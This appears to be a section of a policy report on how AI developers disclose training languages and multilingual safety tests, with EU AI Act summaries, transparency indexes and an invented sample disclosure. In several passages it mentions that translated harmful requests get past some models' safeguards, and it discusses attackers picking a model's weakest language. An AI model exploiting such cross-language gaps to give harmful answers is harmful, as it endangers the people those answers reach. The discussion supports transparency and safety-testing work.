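A company that takes "trained on 31 languages" as a promise of support might offer a product in one of the eight that the assistant barely understands. If a company takes "supports English" as a limit on the assistant's abilities, it has no reason to test or block Spanish. "Tested in 23 languages" leaves out both the failures in Bengali and the fact that 16 of the languages got only the small test. "Tested" may also not refer to safety. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 14 languages besides English but published only exam scores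 for them.

Microsoft tags Phi-4 with a single language code, "en" for English. The tag matches the model's intended use, but readers could easily mistake it for a description of the training data, about 8% of which is multilingual.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers who put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in. In one field, developers "describe the languages covered by the training data", with a focus on the EU's official languages. The summary covers every stage of training, including safety training.

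The template has no field for the amount of text in each language. Developers choose one of three ranges for the total amount of text, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens", and according to the notice, they don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. The template also has no field for which languages the model can use, which were tested for safety, or which are supported. Developers may add these details voluntarily.

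The rules are looser for a company that modifies someone else's model. If the changes are large enough to make the company the legal provider of the new model, it has to describe only the text it added and name the original model. A company that trains a multilingual model further on English examples could therefore truthfully describe its own data as English. Readers would have to look up the original model's summary, which may not exist yet, because developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

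The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty for newer models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How developers have filled in the language field

Developers have interpreted the field very differently, as four summaries show: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5, and Microsoft's data summary for Phi-4. The grades in the table come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* website, where researchers at Trinity College Dublin track and rate the summaries.

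| Model | Description of the languages | Grade for transparency | Grade for usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | "strong English coverage", with EU official languages and others | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | a diverse range, with seven examples: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Basque, Breton and Korean | C | D+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | more than 1,000 languages, in 1,782 combinations of language and script, with the source datasets named | B+ | A+ |
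| Phi-4 | field missing, but another field gives the multilingual share as about 8% | D | F |

None of the four summaries gives the share of any individual language. Only Phi-4's gives a figure for the multilingual share, though it has the lowest grades. Blankvoort and colleagues' method grades each summary as a whole, with 242 checks on everything from contact details to web crawlers, so a good grade doesn't guarantee a good description of the languages.

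Apertus's language documentation is the most useful because the model's source datasets are public, so others can count the text in each language. But the figure of 1,000 languages depends on a classifier's labels, which are least reliable for rare languages, and it doesn't show how many of those languages the model can use.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Phi-4* (2026) lists the missing language field among the faults in Microsoft's summary. However, the model dates from 2024, so the EU doesn't require a summary until 2027, and Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document to meet that requirement.

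Many summaries are missing. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most of the summaries the lab had found lacked detail. The lab has since found 80, but its preliminary list of models without a required summary has grown to 46, including gpt-oss.

### What the EU code of practice adds

Companies can choose to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their mandatory duties under the AI Act. The European Commission says the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few with the most advanced models.

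*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, under which developers give some information "proactively" to companies that build on the model, and other information to authorities only on request. Developers could use the same arrangement to share language details that are too sensitive to publish.

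The safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), is more relevant to testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises one of the chapter's requirements, that tests match both what likely attackers can do and the model's "expected use context". Almost any attacker can use translation software, so the first half of this requirement is a strong argument for testing an English model in other languages too, even though expected use alone might justify testing it only in English. The institute's examples of suitable methods include fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but not translation.

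### Voluntary schemes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on what they disclose. It has no legal force, but its language criterion is more detailed than the EU's. According to the center's *Meta Transparency Report*, a developer earns a point for reporting "all languages which make up at least 1% of the data", with each language's share of documents and the method used to identify the languages. Developers can list text whose language they couldn't identify as "Unknown". The sample answer is 80% English, 5.0% Spanish, 3.0% French, 2.0% Chinese and 10% unknown. Meta scored zero on this question.

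The 1% threshold is too high for a model trained mostly on English. If the English assistant's other languages follow the uneven distribution described earlier, the largest has about 1.25% of the tokens and the second-largest about 0.6%. If their shares of documents are similar, the developer could earn the point by naming only English and the largest other language. That would leave out 29 languages with about 375 billion tokens, including at least 21 of the 22 that need safety tests. DatologyAI's models learned 13 languages from about 0.6% of the training text each, and a developer wouldn't have to name any of those either. A threshold of, say, 1 billion tokens would be more useful than a percentage.

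According to the Frontier Model Forum, the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and to develop tests for under-represented languages and cultures. This is progress. In 2025, Peppin and colleagues looked at several major international AI safety efforts, including commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul, and found that none explicitly or prominently addressed safety across languages. But recognising the need for tests is still far less than publishing a model's results in each language.

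### Should reporting by language be mandatory?

The main argument for a legal duty is that developers have information that others can't easily get. Outsiders can estimate the languages in a closed corpus from the tokenizer, but their estimate may be far from the actual training mix. The European Commission argues that knowing more about the training data helps companies that build on a model to protect language and cultural diversity. Peppin and colleagues want governments to encourage developers to report which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each, partly so that governments can run their own tests in those languages.

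Under voluntary reporting, only two of the nine releases compared earlier came with safety results in named languages other than English. A legal duty can still produce vague answers if it lets developers describe their data however they like, as the EU summaries show. Blankvoort and colleagues found that this freedom made the summaries hard to compare, and recommend more structured questions. A duty to report by language would need a table with fixed columns.

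The mix of training data affects a model's quality, so developers have a legitimate reason to keep the exact mix secret from competitors. For this reason, the Commission deliberately limited the information required in its template. But developers can disclose rough amounts for each language without revealing the exact mix. For example, they could use bands of 1 to 10 billion, 10 to 100 billion and more than 100 billion tokens. Of the English assistant's 30 other languages, 18 would fall in the first band, 11 in the second and one in the third. That is enough detail to choose languages for testing, and it doesn't reveal which websites or books the text came from. Trade secrecy is an even weaker reason to withhold safety results.

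A small test in one language costs little, but tests on biological or cyber weapons are expensive. The Frontier Model Forum points out that export-control laws may restrict who can see the prompts, and that every translator or translation service could leak them. Requiring every test in every language would therefore be unreasonable, but a rule could at least require developers to write "not tested" where that is true, which costs nothing. There is also a precedent for lighter rules for smaller companies, since the EU template already asks them for a shorter list of websites.

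Estimates of the foreign text in a corpus can differ more than tenfold, depending on the filter's error rate. Two developers with different classifiers could report different figures for the same text, and requiring a single figure would make the count look more certain than it is. This is a good reason to require a range and a description of the method rather than require nothing, because even a rough count can distinguish a language with 100 billion tokens from one with 10 million.

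If a developer publishes that a model often fails in Bengali, attackers learn which language to try. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers publish their methods and aggregate results, broken down by language and type of harm, but keep sensitive test items private.

This only partly answers the objection, since even an aggregate result for Bengali shows that the model is weak in Bengali. But the tests by Kanepajs and colleagues cost little, so attackers can find this out for themselves. A small company that builds on the model is less likely to run such a test, so secrecy probably harms the company more than it hinders a determined attacker.

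The exceptions are severe dangers and failures that the developer hasn't fixed yet. A developer of a hosted product can fix the weakness, or block the language, before publishing the result. For biological and cyber weapons, it could publish results for groups of languages and give the details only to authorities and trusted testers. The developer of an open model should finish this work before release.

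### What "out of scope" means

When a developer declares other languages out of scope, it tells companies that they are responsible for testing the model in those languages. But this statement doesn't change the model or show that it is safe. Olmo 3.1 32B and gpt-oss-20b could both be documented as "English only", yet Olmo gave harmful answers to translated requests far more often than gpt-oss-20b did.

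"Out of scope" can also mean that the developer never tested the language, tested it and found failures, or found no problems but doesn't want to provide support. A company planning a Polish product would do its own tests if Polish was untested, look for another model if the developer had found failures, and perhaps go ahead after a few checks if the developer had found no problems. If the developer doesn't say which it means, the company takes on the responsibility without the information it needs.

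### A sample statement

Suppose the English assistant's developer has retrained it with safety examples in several languages and repeated the tests with new prompts, and now offers it as a hosted product. All details and results below are invented.

> **Invented example: Languages of the English assistant, version 2**
>
> The assistant supports only English, and companies that allow other languages must do their own tests. We trained it on 10 trillion tokens, counted with its own tokenizer. We included 500 billion tokens in 30 other languages on purpose, and the appendix lists the amount for each. The remaining 9.5 trillion passed an English filter, and when we read 3,000 lines of this part, we found three in other languages. The assistant gives relevant answers to more than 2% of everyday requests in 22 of the 30 languages. In the other eight, it gave none in 200 attempts per language. We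 ran full safety tests in seven languages, without filters, and speakers of each language read every answer. Out of 150 harmful prompts per language, the assistant gave harmful answers to none in English, Spanish or Hungarian, one each in Chinese and Urdu, three in Bengali and seven in Swahili. Out of 150 harmless prompts per language, it refused between 4 (English) and 13 (Swahili). We ran smaller tests, with 50 prompts per language, in 16 more languages. The assistant gave one harmful answer each in Thai and Amharic, where full tests are under way, and none in the other 14. Our product declines messages in Swahili, Thai and Amharic. We withhold the test prompts, the harmful answers, and the results by language for biological and cyber weapons, but authorities and approved testers can request them. We don't know how safe the assistant is in dialects, in messages that mix languages, in long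 conversations outside English, in languages missing from the appendix, or after further training by others.

The **supported** line comes first because most readers look for it, and it is separate so that nobody confuses it with the other lists.

The **training text** line gives the result of the hand check because the filter isn't perfect. Three of the 3,000 lines checked were in other languages, which suggests a share of 0.1% of the "English" text, but the true share could be from about 0.02% to 0.3%. If foreign and English lines are about equally long in tokens, that range is 2 billion to 28 billion tokens. The **training text** line also names the tokenizer, since another tokenizer would give different counts.

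The **ability** line uses a very low threshold, chosen to find languages that need safety tests, so it doesn't justify advertising the assistant as fluent in 22 languages.

The **full safety tests** line gives counts instead of percentages so readers can judge the uncertainty. For instance, with three harmful answers out of 150, the assistant's true rate in Bengali may still exceed the developer's 2% limit. The refusals of harmless prompts show that the assistant didn't get its low rates of harmful answers by refusing everything.

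The **small safety tests** line is separate because 50 prompts are too few to show that a language meets the 2% limit.

The **restrictions** line lists what the developer's own product blocks and what companies would have to test on their own. Anyone who uses the model without the product's language check would also need to block the three languages.

The **withheld** line lets readers distinguish results that exist but are private from tests that nobody has run.

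Outside researchers can use the **not known** line to decide what to study next. Developers should update it, along with the rest of the language statement, whenever the model changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers who continue training a model to update their public summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary.
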